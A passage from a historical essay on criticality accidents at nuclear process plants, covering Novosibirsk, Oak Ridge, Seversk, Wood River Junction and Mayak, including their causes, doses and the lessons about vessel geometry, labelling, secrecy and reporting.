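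After the first excursion, the staff mixed 20 kg of boric acid with water and sent it to the tanks by the usual route, through the collection vessel and the long pipe. This nearly filled the tanks, but a second excursion occurred that evening. Staff later sampled the liquid and found 0.5 grams of boron per litre, or about 0.65 kg in 1,300 litres. Since 20 kg of boric acid contains about 3.5 kg of boron, most of the boron had apparently not reached the liquid or had not stayed there. The boron that did reach the tanks had also not been stirred into the settled particles.

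For the second attempt, the staff chose lithium chloride, another absorber, because much more of it dissolves in water. They planned to pump it round the tanks continuously. For their own safety, they waited until after the sixth excursion, and started the pumps an hour later. There were no further excursions.

In Idaho, the staff had checked the mixing before draining the column. They added a little lithium to the boric acid fed in at the top and a little cadmium to the boric acid fed in at the bottom, and blew air through to stir the contents. Samples then showed that both tracers had spread throughout the column, so the boron must have spread too.

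No one at Novosibirsk received a significant dose, and the combined dose of the 20 people closest to the tanks was at most 0.4 rem (4 millisievert).

### How 17 kg was enough

The circulating liquid contained 6 grams of uranium per litre, which implied 7.8 kg in the two tanks. The design calculations gave a minimum critical mass of more than 100 kg of uranium-235, at concentrations well above 50 grams per litre. When the investigators filtered the liquid, its uranium concentration dropped to 0.3 grams per litre, so nearly all the uranium in it was in solid particles. Gamma-ray scans of the outside of the tanks, which detected fission products, showed that the uranium was concentrated near the bottom. Staff drained the tanks and found the crust, which they dissolved with nitric acid. In all they recovered 24.4 kg of uranium at an average enrichment of 70 per cent, which contained 17.1 kg of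 uranium-235, less than a fifth of the calculated minimum.

The investigators then built a device to measure the thickness of the tanks from outside. The internal thickness was 132 mm at several points and averaged about 117 mm near the deposits. The share of neutrons that escape through the faces of a wide slab is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its thickness, so the loss at 117 mm is about a fifth to a quarter lower than at 100 mm. A slab only slightly thicker than the minimum for criticality must cover a huge area to go critical, and that area shrinks quickly as the slab thickens. A modest bulge can therefore reduce the critical mass several-fold.

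It isn't clear when the tanks bulged. Vargo (1999), in *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia*, reports a belief that they had been badly made, which would mean they had never matched the design. McLaughlin and colleagues say the cause was unknown, but that investigators suspected gradual deformation over many years. Their account is probably better, because they had help from the plant, while Vargo relied on notes from a Russian specialist's talk and the discussion three months after the accident. The crust lay mainly where the walls bulged, which fits either explanation.

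### The plant as analysed and the plant as it was

Nothing suggests that the Novosibirsk calculation was wrong for 100 mm tanks, but by 1997 the plant no longer had tanks of that thickness, if it ever had. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute none of the 22 process accidents to a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst. However, they couldn't check this for Novosibirsk, the only one of the 22 for which they lacked enough detail to attempt even a rough reconstruction. In Idaho, slow changes caused only part of the mismatch between the analysis and the plant, because the analysts had mistakenly believed since 1974 that the flow must stop.

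The Novosibirsk plant chose to raise the enrichment, and a rule requiring a fresh review of every such change could have caught the problem. The leaking valve, the growing crust, and the oxalate solids that built up at Mayak before its 1957 accident did not result from any decision, so only regular measurement could have caught them. The measurements could have been infrequent, since one analysed sample in Idaho or one look inside the tanks at Novosibirsk would have been enough.

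Measurement had seemed unnecessary at Novosibirsk because the tanks had favourable geometry, the strongest safeguard. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the accident involved both a failed vessel and complacency about safe shapes. The walls of a thin tank and any deposits inside it need inspection as much as fixed absorbers do. After the accident, the plant replaced both tanks and began regular checks for uranium deposits and vessel damage.

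## Oak Ridge, Wood River Junction and Seversk: uranium and plutonium mistaken for something safer

In Idaho and at Novosibirsk, uranium built up out of sight over weeks or years. In four other accidents, between 1958 and 1978, workers moved uranium or plutonium themselves, by opening a valve, pouring out a bottle or setting down a piece of metal. They had mistaken it for water, weak solution or used cleaning fluid, or were wrong about what a container already held.

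### Oak Ridge, 16 June 1958

Building 9212 of the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge recovered highly enriched uranium from solid waste. A pipe carried uranium solution from a newer wing of the building to an older one for the last step. In June 1958 the plant stopped for several days to take stock of its uranium, and staff took apart and cleaned three storage vessels in the older wing. The vessels were pipes 127 mm across, too narrow to go critical with the solutions the plant used. By Monday 16 June, only the newer wing had restarted.

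Before restarting the older wing, staff had to test the vessels for leaks by filling them with water and then draining it into an ordinary 55-gallon (208-litre) drum. A valve between the wings had been leaking since the early hours of the morning, and uranium solution had collected in one of the vessels, but staff believed that only the water would come out.

The night shift had seen signs of the leak. At about one o'clock the supervisor noticed uranium solution in a glass standpipe and told an operator to drain it. By five o'clock there was solution in it again. They traced it to a valve next to the standpipe and closed the valve, so the leak was no longer visible, but its source remained. Accounts conflict on whether the supervisor told his replacement at the seven o'clock handover, and nobody wrote it in the log.

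Another supervisor came in at eight to oversee the leak test. He knew that staff had cleaned the vessels the week before and that the wing was still idle, so he saw no need to check the panel that showed their liquid levels. He told his operators to check the valve from the newer wing, and at about 1:30 p.m. one of them forced it fully shut. The valve had not been completely closed, which was another warning, but nobody seems to have wondered what had already come through.

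Shortly before two o'clock the operators opened the drain. The pipes were laid out so that the uranium solution ran into the drum before the water. A man with six years' experience of uranium work stood by the drum to watch for anything unusual, but yellow solution flowed into it for about 15 minutes before he noticed. McLaughlin and colleagues could not explain the delay. At 2:05 he saw yellow-brown fumes and stepped away, and a few seconds later he saw a blue flash. The drum then held about 56 litres of solution containing 2.1 kg of uranium-235, in a pool 23 cm deep and 55 cm wide.

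The drain was still open, and the incoming liquid raised the reactivity for about 11 minutes before it began to lower it. The pool probably grew deeper and more compact at first and gained another 0.4 kg of uranium-235, until the water diluted it too far. In a full drum, the uranium's concentration would have been about 12 grams per litre, barely above the minimum for criticality, whatever the volume. The reaction stopped after about 20 minutes.

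McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the initial burst produced about 6 × 10¹⁶ of the 1.3 × 10¹⁸ fissions, or less than 5 per cent. Anyone who stayed in the room would have received a far larger dose. The alarm sounded almost at once and everyone left, which McLaughlin and colleagues believe saved at least one life. Five people received 298 to 461 rem (3 to 4.6 sievert), and three received 29 to 87 rem (0.3 to 0.9 sievert). According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents* (1971), the man at the drum was one to two metres from it and the others were about 5 to 15 metres away.

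A log entry about the night's leak might have prevented the accident, but only if the day staff had read it and understood what it meant for the leak test. The level panel was a better check because it would have shown liquid in a supposedly empty vessel even to someone who knew nothing about the night before.

### Seversk, 30 January 1963

Ten months before the solvent accident in the vacuum system at Seversk, a misplaced decimal point caused an accident in another part of the Siberian Chemical Combine. A waste recovery line there dissolved dry, uranium-bearing residue in nitric acid. Its 50-litre vessels were wide enough to go critical, and the only safeguard was a limit of 400 grams of uranium in each dissolving vessel. Staff relied entirely on laboratory analysis of the residue to stay within that limit. The laboratory could report the uranium content either in grams per kilogram of residue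 or as a fraction of the residue's mass.

On 30 January two containers arrived with a measured uranium mass fraction of about 0.18, or 180 grams per kilogram. The shift supervisor wrote 18 grams per kilogram in the work orders. An operator then loaded 7 kg of residue, believing it contained 126 grams of uranium when it contained about 1,260 grams.

This was three times the limit, but not enough to go critical. After a shift change, another operator finished dissolving the residue, moved the solution to a collection vessel, took a sample, and later telephoned the laboratory for the result. The laboratory read out the figure for a different vessel, whose solution was ten times weaker. The figure matched what the operator expected from the work orders.

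The new supervisor decided to reuse this apparently weak solution on the next batch, which had the same decimal error, to save time dissolving in acid. By the recorded figures, the dissolving vessel would have held about 250 grams of uranium, well within the limit, but it held more than 2,500. The solution was still subcritical in this vessel, which was 32 cm across. Staff then filtered it in 10-litre portions into a collection vessel 39 cm across, where the same liquid formed a shorter, more compact cylinder, and at 6:10 p.m. it went critical.

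Eight weaker excursions followed over about ten hours, as solution thrown into the pipes ran back and the vessel cooled. They stopped when staff drained some of the solution into five-litre containers. The total was 7.9 × 10¹⁷ fissions. Four people about ten metres away received doses of 6 to 17 rad (0.06 to 0.17 gray).

The sample from the collection vessel should have revealed the error, because the correct result would have been ten times higher than expected. McLaughlin and colleagues call it an unfortunate coincidence that the wrong result matched the expected one, but it may have been less of a coincidence than it seems. If most vessels on a waste line hold weak solution, a result from the wrong vessel will usually be low and reassure someone who expects a low result. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute two process accidents directly to results misreported by telephone, this one and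 one at Mayak, and recommend that important data always be passed on in writing. A written result with the vessel's number on it would at least have let the operator notice the mix-up.

### Wood River Junction, 24 July 1964

The United Nuclear Corporation opened a plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in March 1964 to recover highly enriched uranium from the waste of fuel factories. None of the nine operators had worked with nuclear material before, according to *Report of the AEC Technical Review Committee* (Bills, Doan and colleagues, 1964), an inquiry for the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed the plant.

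The plant used trichloroethane to remove traces of oily solvent from its uranium solution. The designers expected each batch to last six months to a year, but it became contaminated with uranium in about a week. To recover this uranium, operators shook the trichloroethane by hand with sodium carbonate solution in 11-litre bottles. The bottles were five inches (127 mm) across, a favourable geometry, but a full one weighed 30 to 40 pounds (14 to 18 kg), and operators had to rock it across their shoulders.

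On 16 July an operator asked whether he could wash the trichloroethane in a third-floor tank that had a stirrer. The plant made up sodium carbonate solution in this tank, which was 457 mm across and had never been meant for uranium. The operator's supervisor agreed, provided the uranium content did not exceed 800 parts per million. *Nuclear Incident at United Nuclear Corporation* (Allison, Shapiro and colleagues, 1964), the company's own investigation, reports that the supervisor personally analysed samples from five bottles that day before choosing one to wash. The operator passed the method on to Robert Peabody, who worked the next shift. A second supervisor was indignant when he heard but came round, while the third supervisor and the plant superintendent never knew. The licence did not cover washing trichloroethane by any method, and the shortcut that led to the Tokaimura accident 35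 years later was also unlicensed.

On 23 July staff found that uranium crystals had plugged the evaporator. They melted the crystals out with steam and collected the concentrated solution in the same kind of 11-litre bottle. According to Allison and colleagues, the plant had never before put such concentrated solution in these bottles. One bottle, which an operator labelled "Bottle Y", contained 256 grams of uranium per litre. The solution had about the same density as trichloroethane, so a person could not tell the two apart by lifting the bottles.

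The next evening Peabody asked his supervisor whether he should wash some trichloroethane, and the supervisor told him it wasn't necessary. Peabody fetched a bottle anyway and carried it up to the third floor. It was Bottle Y, but he believed it was trichloroethane with a trace of uranium. At 6:06 he poured it into the tank, where the stirrer was running in 41 litres of carbonate solution. When he had nearly emptied the bottle, there was a flash, and about a fifth of the liquid shot out of the tank and over him. The burst produced about 10¹⁷ fissions. Peabody ran to an emergency hut about 180 metres away. He had received about 10,000 rad (100 gray), and he died 49 hours later.

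After the accident, the label from Bottle Y, which correctly described the contents, was found on the floor near the cart that had held the bottle. Solvent on the outside of these bottles had made gummed labels and adhesive tape fail, so the plant attached labels with rubber bands, which the solvent may also have weakened. Peabody had complained to his supervisor shortly before that some bottles were mislabelled. The operator who filled the bottle had also blocked it off with ropes and posts as a precaution. Peabody said before he died that he had looked for an empty bottle, found none, and decided to empty one that he thought contained trichloroethane. Bills and colleagues could not reconcile this with the ropes, which he would have had to move. A lost label would explain why he misjudged the contents, but not why he went behind the ropes.

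The plant's written procedures required operators to treat material in process as though it were full of uranium until someone had analysed it. Analysing the bottle first, as the supervisor had done on 16 July, would have revealed the mistake. The plant also had washing equipment of favourable geometry, designed by the third supervisor, but nobody had installed it yet.

There was almost certainly a second excursion. Ninety to 105 minutes after the accident, the superintendent and the shift supervisor went in to drain the tank. The superintendent switched off the stirrer, and the two men started down the stairs. Stirring had made the liquid hollow in the middle and filled it with small bubbles, which let neutrons escape. Once the liquid settled, it went critical again. At Los Alamos in 1958, by contrast, switching a stirrer on had started the reaction.

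Neither man noticed anything, because the alarm was still sounding from the first burst and no more liquid left the tank. The evidence came later from their doses, about 100 rad (1 gray) for the supervisor and 60 rad (0.6 gray) for the superintendent, which were too high for what they said they had done. The superintendent had been closer to the tank, but he had probably passed the supervisor on the stairs before the reaction began. Bills and colleagues thought this explanation the most likely but not definitively proven, while McLaughlin and colleagues treat it as established. The committee advised that after a criticality accident nobody should disturb the system until competent people have made a plan, except to save a life.

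The Charlestown Citizens Alliance, a local residents' group that holds the company responsible, writes in *60 Year Anniversary Of United Nuclear Accident in Charlestown* (2024) that many people blamed Peabody for years. Revitalization (2016) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission charged the company with 14 violations, eight of them directly involved in the accident, but imposed no fines. The committee's findings mostly support the residents. Peabody washed a bottle he didn't need to wash and probably moved a barrier to get it, but two supervisors had approved the tank, and the company had left its operators to improvise a way to handle contaminated solvent.

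### Seversk, 13 December 1978

The last of the four accidents was the only one of the 22 process accidents to involve solid metal. A department at Seversk handled plutonium ingots of up to 4 kg in a row of connected gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that workers reach into through fixed gloves. The ingots travelled in steel containers lined with plastic and cadmium. The lining blocked neutrons so well that staff could safely put any number of containers side by side.

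The container's design did not limit how many ingots could be placed inside. Plutonium in this form is so dense that 4 kg takes up only about a fifth of a litre. A general rule allowed two ingots in a container if together they weighed no more than 4 kg, but the glovebox where the accident happened had a stricter limit of one. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the plant assumed that its staff were too proficient and disciplined to exceed the limit by more than a factor of two.

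On 13 December an operator was replacing finished ingots with new ones. He was under pressure to work quickly and asked a colleague to help, which the rules forbade. He told the colleague to take two finished ingots away and put new ones in their containers. The colleague, who had no written instructions, instead moved a different ingot into a container that already held one, and put a single new ingot in its place. The operator came back and assumed his colleague had done as he asked. He picked up the two finished ingots, mistaking them for the new ones, and put them into the container that now held two.

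As he put in the fourth ingot, he felt a surge of heat and saw a flash. The container held 10.68 kg of plutonium. The metal expanded, and the last ingot either came out in his hand or was thrown out, which ended the burst after about 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions. He received about 250 rad (2.5 gray) to the body and more than 2,000 rad (20 gray) to the hands and arms. Surgeons amputated his arms up to the elbows. Seven other people received 5 to 60 rad (0.05 to 0.6 gray).

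Looking into the container would have prevented the accident, although it stood behind others and was hard to see into. A container with room for only one ingot would have made looking unnecessary. In its assumption about discipline, the plant had also considered only one person making one large error, but here two people each made a fairly ordinary one. The colleague's mistake alone would have left two ingots in the container. If the colleague had done as he was told, the operator's mistake would have left three, which the accident showed to be subcritical.

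### Why paper limits fail differently from shapes

A vessel's shape usually departs from its design gradually, but a wrong number or name can introduce an error of any size at once. The tanks at Novosibirsk were at most a third thicker than designed, while the error at Seversk in 1963 was a factor of ten. At Wood River Junction, trichloroethane at the agreed limit of 800 parts per million would have brought about 11 grams of uranium into the tank. Bottle Y contained about 2.8 kg, or 250 times as much. Few safety margins can absorb errors this large. The 400-gram limit at Seversk was less than a sixth of the amount that went critical, but a tenfold error exceeded that margin.

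Mistaken beliefs can also lead people to skip or misread the checks that would correct them. The day supervisor at Oak Ridge believed the vessels were clean, so he didn't look at the level panel, which could have shown him they weren't. The operator at Seversk accepted a result from the wrong vessel because it agreed with the wrong work order.

A container with a safe shape prevents criticality even when people are wrong about what it holds, but only while the solution stays inside. Bottle Y held more than three times the smallest mass of enriched uranium that can go critical in water, and the solution became dangerous only when Peabody poured it into a wide tank. Favourable geometry therefore still depends on people identifying the solution correctly wherever an unsafe vessel is within reach. The drum and the carbonate tank were easy to overlook because neither was meant to hold uranium.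 McLaughlin and colleagues advise against wide vessels wherever concentrated solution might be present, not only where it is supposed to be.

Inspectors also have different amounts of time to find the two kinds of failure. They could have measured the tanks at Novosibirsk on any day for years, but Bottle Y existed for less than two days, and a misheard telephone result may matter for only a few hours. Inspectors are unlikely to catch a particular mix-up, but they can find the habits that make one likely, such as labels held on with rubber bands, results in two formats, or operators washing solvent in an unapproved tank. At Wood River Junction nobody was looking for these habits. The manager responsible for nuclear safety worked in Missouri and had last visited in January, before the plant opened, and the regulator had not visited in the 131 days since the plant started.

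Bills and colleagues, whose committee included Hugh Paxton, recommended clear and reliable identification, and special marking and storage for the most dangerous lots. Bottle Y had a descriptive label, its own cart and a rope barrier, so it nearly met that standard, but Peabody still took it. They also recommended inexpensive aids that make the right procedure easy and the wrong one difficult, which would have helped more. Such aids could include a bottle that looks different from the others or a tank that uranium bottles cannot reach.

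Controlling the shape of vessels does not prevent every kind of accident. Seversk replaced its wide vessels in 1964 and had no further accident with solutions up to 1999. Its one later accident involved ingots, which need a container that limits how many it can hold rather than a narrow pipe.

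## The Mayak plant, 1953 to 1968: repeated accidents under secrecy

Seven of the 22 known process accidents worldwide happened at Mayak, the closed plutonium site in the southern Urals, compared with four at Seversk. The Mayak accidents caused five of the nine deaths in process accidents, including those of three experimenters in January 1958. The Soviet authorities kept all seven accidents secret from the outside world for decades. Mayak is therefore a good test of the common explanation that accidents recur because people cannot learn from failures they never hear about.

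The Soviet Union built Mayak after the Second World War to make plutonium for its first atomic bomb. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), about 40,000 prisoners built the plant hurriedly and in great secrecy, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in 1949. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency reports that prisoners also carried out highly technical procedures. According to *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012), Moscow then demanded more bombs in less time, and 17,245 workers received radiation overdoses between 1948 and 1958.

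### March 1953: five litres that nobody recorded

One building at Mayak purified plutonium solution from reactor fuel. Between stages, the plant stored the solution in steel vessels 40 cm across, each with a capacity of about 40 litres. Seven stood in a concrete cell, and when the plant needed more, it put another eight in the corridor outside. Solution could go critical in vessels this wide, so safety depended on two rules. No vessel could hold more than 500 grams of plutonium, and vessels 2, 4 and 6 in the cell had to stay empty to reduce the exchange of neutrons between the others. A physicist gave part-time advice on criticality, but the operators had no training in it, and the building had no criticality alarm.

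The log for Sunday 15 March shows that staff were already breaking both rules. Vessels 2 and 4 were in use, and three vessels held between 566 and 672 grams each. Two deliveries were due, so the shift planned to empty vessels 2 and 4 into vessel 18 in the corridor. According to the log, vessel 18 was empty, and the transfer would leave it with 26 litres containing 624 grams, a quarter over the limit.

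But someone had moved five litres from vessel 1 into vessel 18 without recording it, and investigators never found out who or when. So the transfer brought vessel 18 to 31 litres and about 850 grams. The investigators' experiments and calculations put the critical amount at 30 litres and 825 grams, so the vessel would have stayed subcritical without the extra five litres.

The operator at vessel 18 disconnected the hose, saw the liquid foaming violently and felt that the vessel was hot. He reconnected the hose, and he and a colleague drew the solution back into vessel 4, added water and acid to cool it, and divided it between two other vessels. McLaughlin and colleagues explain that the reaction did not restart because some solution had escaped into a glass trap in the vacuum line. Neither operator realised that a chain reaction had occurred. They expected no ill effects, told nobody, and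 then received a delivery of 614 grams into vessel 5, which put that vessel over the limit too.

The plant investigated only after the operator from the corridor fell ill two days later. The solution had nearly boiled, which implied a temperature rise of about 60°C and about 2 × 10¹⁷ fissions. The operator had received about 1,000 rad (10 gray) and his colleague about 100 rad (1 gray). Surgeons amputated both of the operator's legs, but he lived for another 35 years. Vargo, who knew the dose but not the outcome, reasoned in 1999 that the operator should have died within a week.

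### April 1957: a crust in the receiving vessel

The next accident happened on 21 April 1957 in a building that handled highly enriched uranium. It killed an operator who, according to McLaughlin and colleagues, had followed the procedures and broken no criticality rule. Staff added oxalic acid to a uranium solution, which turned most of the uranium into solid particles that were caught by a cloth filter. The remaining liquid ran into a horizontal vessel 45 cm across that could hold about 100 litres.

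This liquid was supposed to contain very little uranium. But warmer or more acidic liquid keeps more uranium dissolved, and the equipment had no thermometer. As the liquid cooled in the receiving vessel, uranium solidified and slowly formed a thin, hard crust on the lower wall. Defects in the filter cloth may have let more uranium through.

Each batch could contain up to 800 grams of uranium. Operators compared the uranium going in with the uranium coming out, and could start the next batch if the difference was under 5 per cent. Nobody kept a running total of the differences. A full batch could leave almost 40 grams behind, so about 85 full batches could have left 3.4 kg without failing a check. The plant later found 3.06 kg of uranium-235 in the vessel, which is 3.4 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment.

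Cleaning should have removed the crust. Staff had cleaned the vessels mechanically until two months before the accident, when the plant switched to a simple acid flush because mechanical cleaning contaminated people and interrupted production. McLaughlin and colleagues think this change was probably a major contributor. Radiation staff checked the equipment from outside with portable gamma-ray instruments but had reported no increase.

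On the day of the accident, the operator saw the filter cloth bulge and some of the solids spill onto the glovebox floor. The operator put them back in the filter by hand and felt ill within seconds. Gas kept escaping for about ten minutes, until enough solution had moved into a neighbouring vacuum trap to stop the reaction. The building had no criticality alarm, and the operators had no criticality training. Fifteen to twenty minutes after the accident, a radiation worker called to the room measured intense gamma rays and ordered everyone out. The operator had received about 3,000 rad (30 gray) and died 12 days later. Five other people received about 300 rad (3 gray) or more and had temporary radiation sickness.

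Vargo writes that staff did not clean the equipment regularly and made errors in accounting for the uranium. McLaughlin and colleagues, who had help from a Mayak specialist, write that cleaning was scheduled but that the plant itself had made it less thorough. Their account is probably better, and if so, following the procedures exactly would not have prevented the accident.

The plant resumed the process within days, using essentially the same equipment. It added a radiation meter to the glovebox, revised the instructions and improved the training.

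### December 1960: 682 grams entered as 400

By 1960 Mayak had criticality alarms, at least in the building where it recovered plutonium from waste solutions. The process had three rounds of precipitation, and its safety depended entirely on a limit of 400 grams of plutonium in the first vessel. On 1 and 2 December, staff added three batches of waste, and the third took the total from 371 to 660 grams. A fourth batch the next day raised it to 682. The shift production engineer then changed the log to show 400 grams. On 4 December, after the plutonium had moved to a vessel for the second round, the same engineer broke the procedures again by adding another 115 grams.

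At about 10:25 p.m. on 5 December, an operator began moving the solution into a 40-litre holding vessel 35 cm across. He was alone, although the procedures required two operators. An alarm detector four and a half metres away started to sound on and off, so he left the transfer running and went to tell his supervisor. Leaving may have saved his life, because the whole alarm system sounded shortly afterwards.

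Everyone went to an underground tunnel, as the emergency procedure required. The radiation kept rising and falling, and switching off the vacuum an hour and a half later did not stop the fluctuations. At about a quarter past midnight, three operators went in during a lull and spent 10 to 12 seconds resetting valves. Staff then drew five litres into another vessel, which ended the reaction. They drew no more in case the second vessel also went critical. Nobody received more than about 2 rem (0.02 sievert).

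The records contained other errors besides the false entry. Even by the original figures, the vessels and bottles should have held only about 780 grams, but staff recovered 1,003 grams from them. Some of the difference may have been left over from earlier batches. Vargo reports that errors in the plutonium mass sometimes reached 100 per cent, although the procedures allowed only 20 per cent, and that corrections often did not show who had made them.

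The next two accidents caused no serious exposures. In September 1962 staff loaded plutonium-rich scrap into a dissolving vessel whose limit assumed scrap with 1 per cent plutonium. The vessel held 1,324 grams of plutonium, about three times the limit, and went critical three times. In December 1965 an operator received the laboratory result for the wrong batch by telephone and loaded about 2.2 kg of uranium into a vessel with a limit of 300 grams, which went critical 11 times.

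### December 1968: a supervisor goes back in

McLaughlin and colleagues report that by 1968 Soviet plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of their wide process vessels. On 10 December that year, a shift supervisor at Mayak had his operators use a wide vessel that was not part of the process.

Two 1,000-litre tanks in a basement collected very weak plutonium solution, each with a limit of 400 grams of plutonium. A research project nearby was testing solvents, and after changes to the pipes, some solvent had got into one of the tanks unnoticed. That evening, a sample indicated that the tank contained about 480 grams. The regulations required two more samples, and both turned out to be partly solvent. The supervisor told staff to pour off the solvent before sending the samples for analysis, so the analysis did not measure the plutonium in it. The solvent later proved to contain 55 grams of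 plutonium per litre, compared with 0.5 in the watery solution.

The supervisor didn't wait for the results. The tank was over its limit by about 80 grams of plutonium, so he decided to remove the solvent and then move some of the watery solution to the other tank. Two operators used a vacuum line to suck the solvent into a 20-litre glass bottle, then emptied the bottle into a 60-litre steel vessel. The regulations prohibited both the improvised equipment and the wide vessel. The liquid was dark brown, a sign of high plutonium concentration. On the second filling, the bottle began to take in watery solution as well, so the operators stopped, and one of them asked the supervisor what to do. The supervisor told him to continue. As the operator emptied the bottle into the vessel, he saw a flash and felt a pulse of heat. The vessel held about 1.6 kg of plutonium.

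The alarm sounded at 10:35 p.m. and everyone went to the tunnel. The radiation control supervisor informed the plant managers and strictly warned the staff not to go back. A second, weaker excursion followed at 11:50. The shift supervisor still insisted on returning. The radiation supervisor resisted but finally went with him. The radiation kept rising as they approached, so the radiation supervisor forbade him to go further. The shift supervisor then tricked him into leaving and entered the basement alone.

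Nobody saw what he did there, but solution on the floor near a drain suggests that he tried to move the vessel or pour out its contents. His action caused the third and largest excursion. He received about 2,450 rem (24.5 sievert) and died about a month later. The operator, who had received about 700 rem (7 sievert) from the first excursion, lost both legs and a hand and was still alive 31 years later.

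The plant's managers arrived at 12:45, less than an hour after the second excursion, and made a plan. By seven in the morning, staff had drawn the remaining solution into safe containers through a long hose. In their general lessons, McLaughlin and colleagues write that at least one fatal accident came from a supervisor's excessive concern to bring a process back within its limits before managers found out, a description that matches this accident.

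### How the accidents became known

A criticality accident is easy to hide, because it usually leaves no trace outside the plant. The explosion of a waste tank at Mayak later in 1957, known as the Kyshtym disaster, released radioactive material over a large area. The authorities tightly restricted information about it, but the exiled scientist Zhores Medvedev wrote a book about it in Britain, according to *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). No comparable account of the criticality accidents reached Western specialists. Earlier editions of the American accident review contained one Soviet entry, dated "1953 or 1954". McLaughlin and colleagues checked it with Russian experts and deleted it, because it originally referred to some other kind of radiation exposure.

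American and Russian weapons scientists began working together in 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*. By 1994 Los Alamos was in contact with four Russian institutes about criticality safety, including the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering at Obninsk, which oversees criticality safety at all four Russian sites that had process accidents. Three of its specialists wrote the joint review with three Americans, using original Russian notes and the recollections of people with personal knowledge of the accidents. The work took nearly eight years, and the Americans often telephoned their Russian colleagues at home late at night. During a visit to Los Alamos, Gennadiy Starodubtsev of Mayak answered questions for a whole evening, then for another four hours two evenings later, and received only a meal each time. According to the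 review, he wanted to contribute to an accurate and complete account of the seven accidents.

After the accidents at Novosibirsk and Sarov in 1997, the American organisers of a course for Russian regulators asked their hosts for a history of such accidents. Vladimir Frolov of the Obninsk institute gave a talk that August, and Vargo published notes on it in April 1999. The joint review, a longer account, came out in May 2000. Frolov was also one of its authors, so the two accounts are not independent, but they disagree on some details. For example, the fatal burst in the 1968 accident is half the size of the first burst in Vargo's notes but about three times its size in the joint review.

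The list may still be incomplete. Vargo noted that the United States had reported 21 accidents in critical research between 1946 and 1966, while Russia had reported only one in its whole history. A year later the joint review added five more Russian ones. The 1953 accident became known only because a man fell ill, and a weaker burst in the same building could easily have gone unreported. The historian Kate Brown writes that the official history of Mayak records three accidents in four decades, but that accidents occurred throughout production there, starting on the first day. She means accidents of every kind, but the seven criticality accidents alone are more than twice the official figure.

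### Whether lessons travelled

The online essay *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* gives the strongest version of the secrecy argument, which is that the Soviet nuclear industry withheld information about its accidents even from its own managers and operators. Brown adds that security officials made Mayak's workers memorise complicated procedures but kept them ignorant of the dangers of the materials they handled.

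The accidents of 1953 and 1957 support this in part. The 1953 accident showed that operators could fail to recognise a chain reaction, but four years later operators in another building at the same site still had no criticality training and no alarm. Brown's point about memorised procedures fits this period less well, because by 1953 the shifts had written instructions and a log. The lack of training could also have had a simpler cause, since Brown writes that plant leaders cut corners on training and safety to save money.

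After 1957 the plant did learn from its accidents, at least about alarms.

| Accident at Mayak | Limit | Amount in the vessel | Criticality alarm | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1953 | 500 g of plutonium | about 850 g | no | 0 |
| April 1957 | 800 g of uranium per batch | about 3.4 kg | no | 1 |
| January 1958 | an experiment | not comparable | no | 3 |
| December 1960 | 400 g of plutonium | about 890 g | yes | 0 |
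| September 1962 | roughly 440 g of plutonium | 1.3 kg | yes | 0 |
| December 1965 | 300 g of uranium | 2.2 kg | yes | 0 |
| December 1968 | wide vessel prohibited | about 1.6 kg of plutonium | yes | 1 |

The alarms only partly explain why no one died in the accidents from 1960 to 1965. In 1962 the operators may have been on a break when the first burst came, and the vessel had lead shielding. The alarm did help in 1965, when the operator left as soon as it briefly sounded, as he had been trained to do, and the reaction went on for hours. An alarm could not have saved the three people who were holding the vessel in January 1958.

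Detectors at Mayak in 1960 and at Seversk in 1963 had the same alarm setting, 110 milliroentgens an hour, which suggests a shared standard. But staff could mistake a real alarm for a false one. Vargo describes a 1961 accident at Seversk in which uranium collected in the oil of a vacuum pump. The alarm sounded and everyone left, but a survey with portable instruments found nothing unusual, so staff decided that the alarm was false. Three hours later they restarted the process and caused a second burst, which gave an operator half a metre away about 200 rad (2 gray).

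Lessons about the causes of accidents seem to have spread less between sites. The telephone error at Mayak in 1965 closely resembles one at Seversk nearly three years earlier. Unnoticed solvent caused an accident at Seversk in 1963 and another at Mayak in 1968. Seversk had replaced nearly all its wide vessels by September 1964, but Mayak was still using dissolving vessels 45 cm across in December 1965 and replaced most of them in the two or three years after that year's accident. This is consistent with the sites not sharing their experience, but Mayak may also have heard about the Seversk accidents and not acted.

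Accidents also recurred at American plants, even though those plants published theirs. From 1958 to 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union each had six process accidents. Two of the American ones happened 15 months apart at the Idaho plant, where staff must have known about the first when the second occurred. Both probably began when air pushed uranium solution out of narrow pipes. In October 1959 an operator with a broken pressure gauge opened an air valve too far. The air drove the solution over a loop in the pipe, and about 200 litres siphoned into a 15,400-litre tank. In January 1961 a bubble of high-pressure air, probably left from clearing a blocked line, forced about 40 litres up into a section 60 cm across.

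The record after 1964 fits better with the idea that openness helps prevent accidents, since Soviet plants had three more process accidents by the end of 1968 while American plants had none until 1978. But three accidents are too few to establish a difference, and any difference could also be due to how much material each country processed. Foreign experience could not have prevented the accidents of 1953, 1957 and January 1958, because no process accident had yet happened in the West.

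### Wide vessels, output and the fear of reporting

A lack of data on critical masses is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Even before Mayak had its own measurements, it set limits below the critical amounts. The vessels that went critical in 1953, 1960, 1962 and 1965 held between 1.7 and more than 7 times the permitted amount. In 1957 every batch could be within its limit while the total was not. Better data might have led the plant to set lower limits. In vessel 18, for example, two loads of 500 grams would have exceeded the 825 grams needed for criticality, but two loads of 400 grams would not. But staff were already ignoring the 500-gram limit, and a stricter one would have been harder to obey.

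The wide vessels contributed more to the accidents. Vargo calls unsafe geometry the leading cause of the Russian accidents between 1953 and 1978 and says that safe vessels could have prevented nine of them. Safe vessels would almost certainly have prevented the Mayak accidents of 1953, 1957, 1960, 1962 and 1965. McLaughlin and colleagues say that Soviet plants used wide vessels to maximise production, so the demand for output was also a cause of the accidents.

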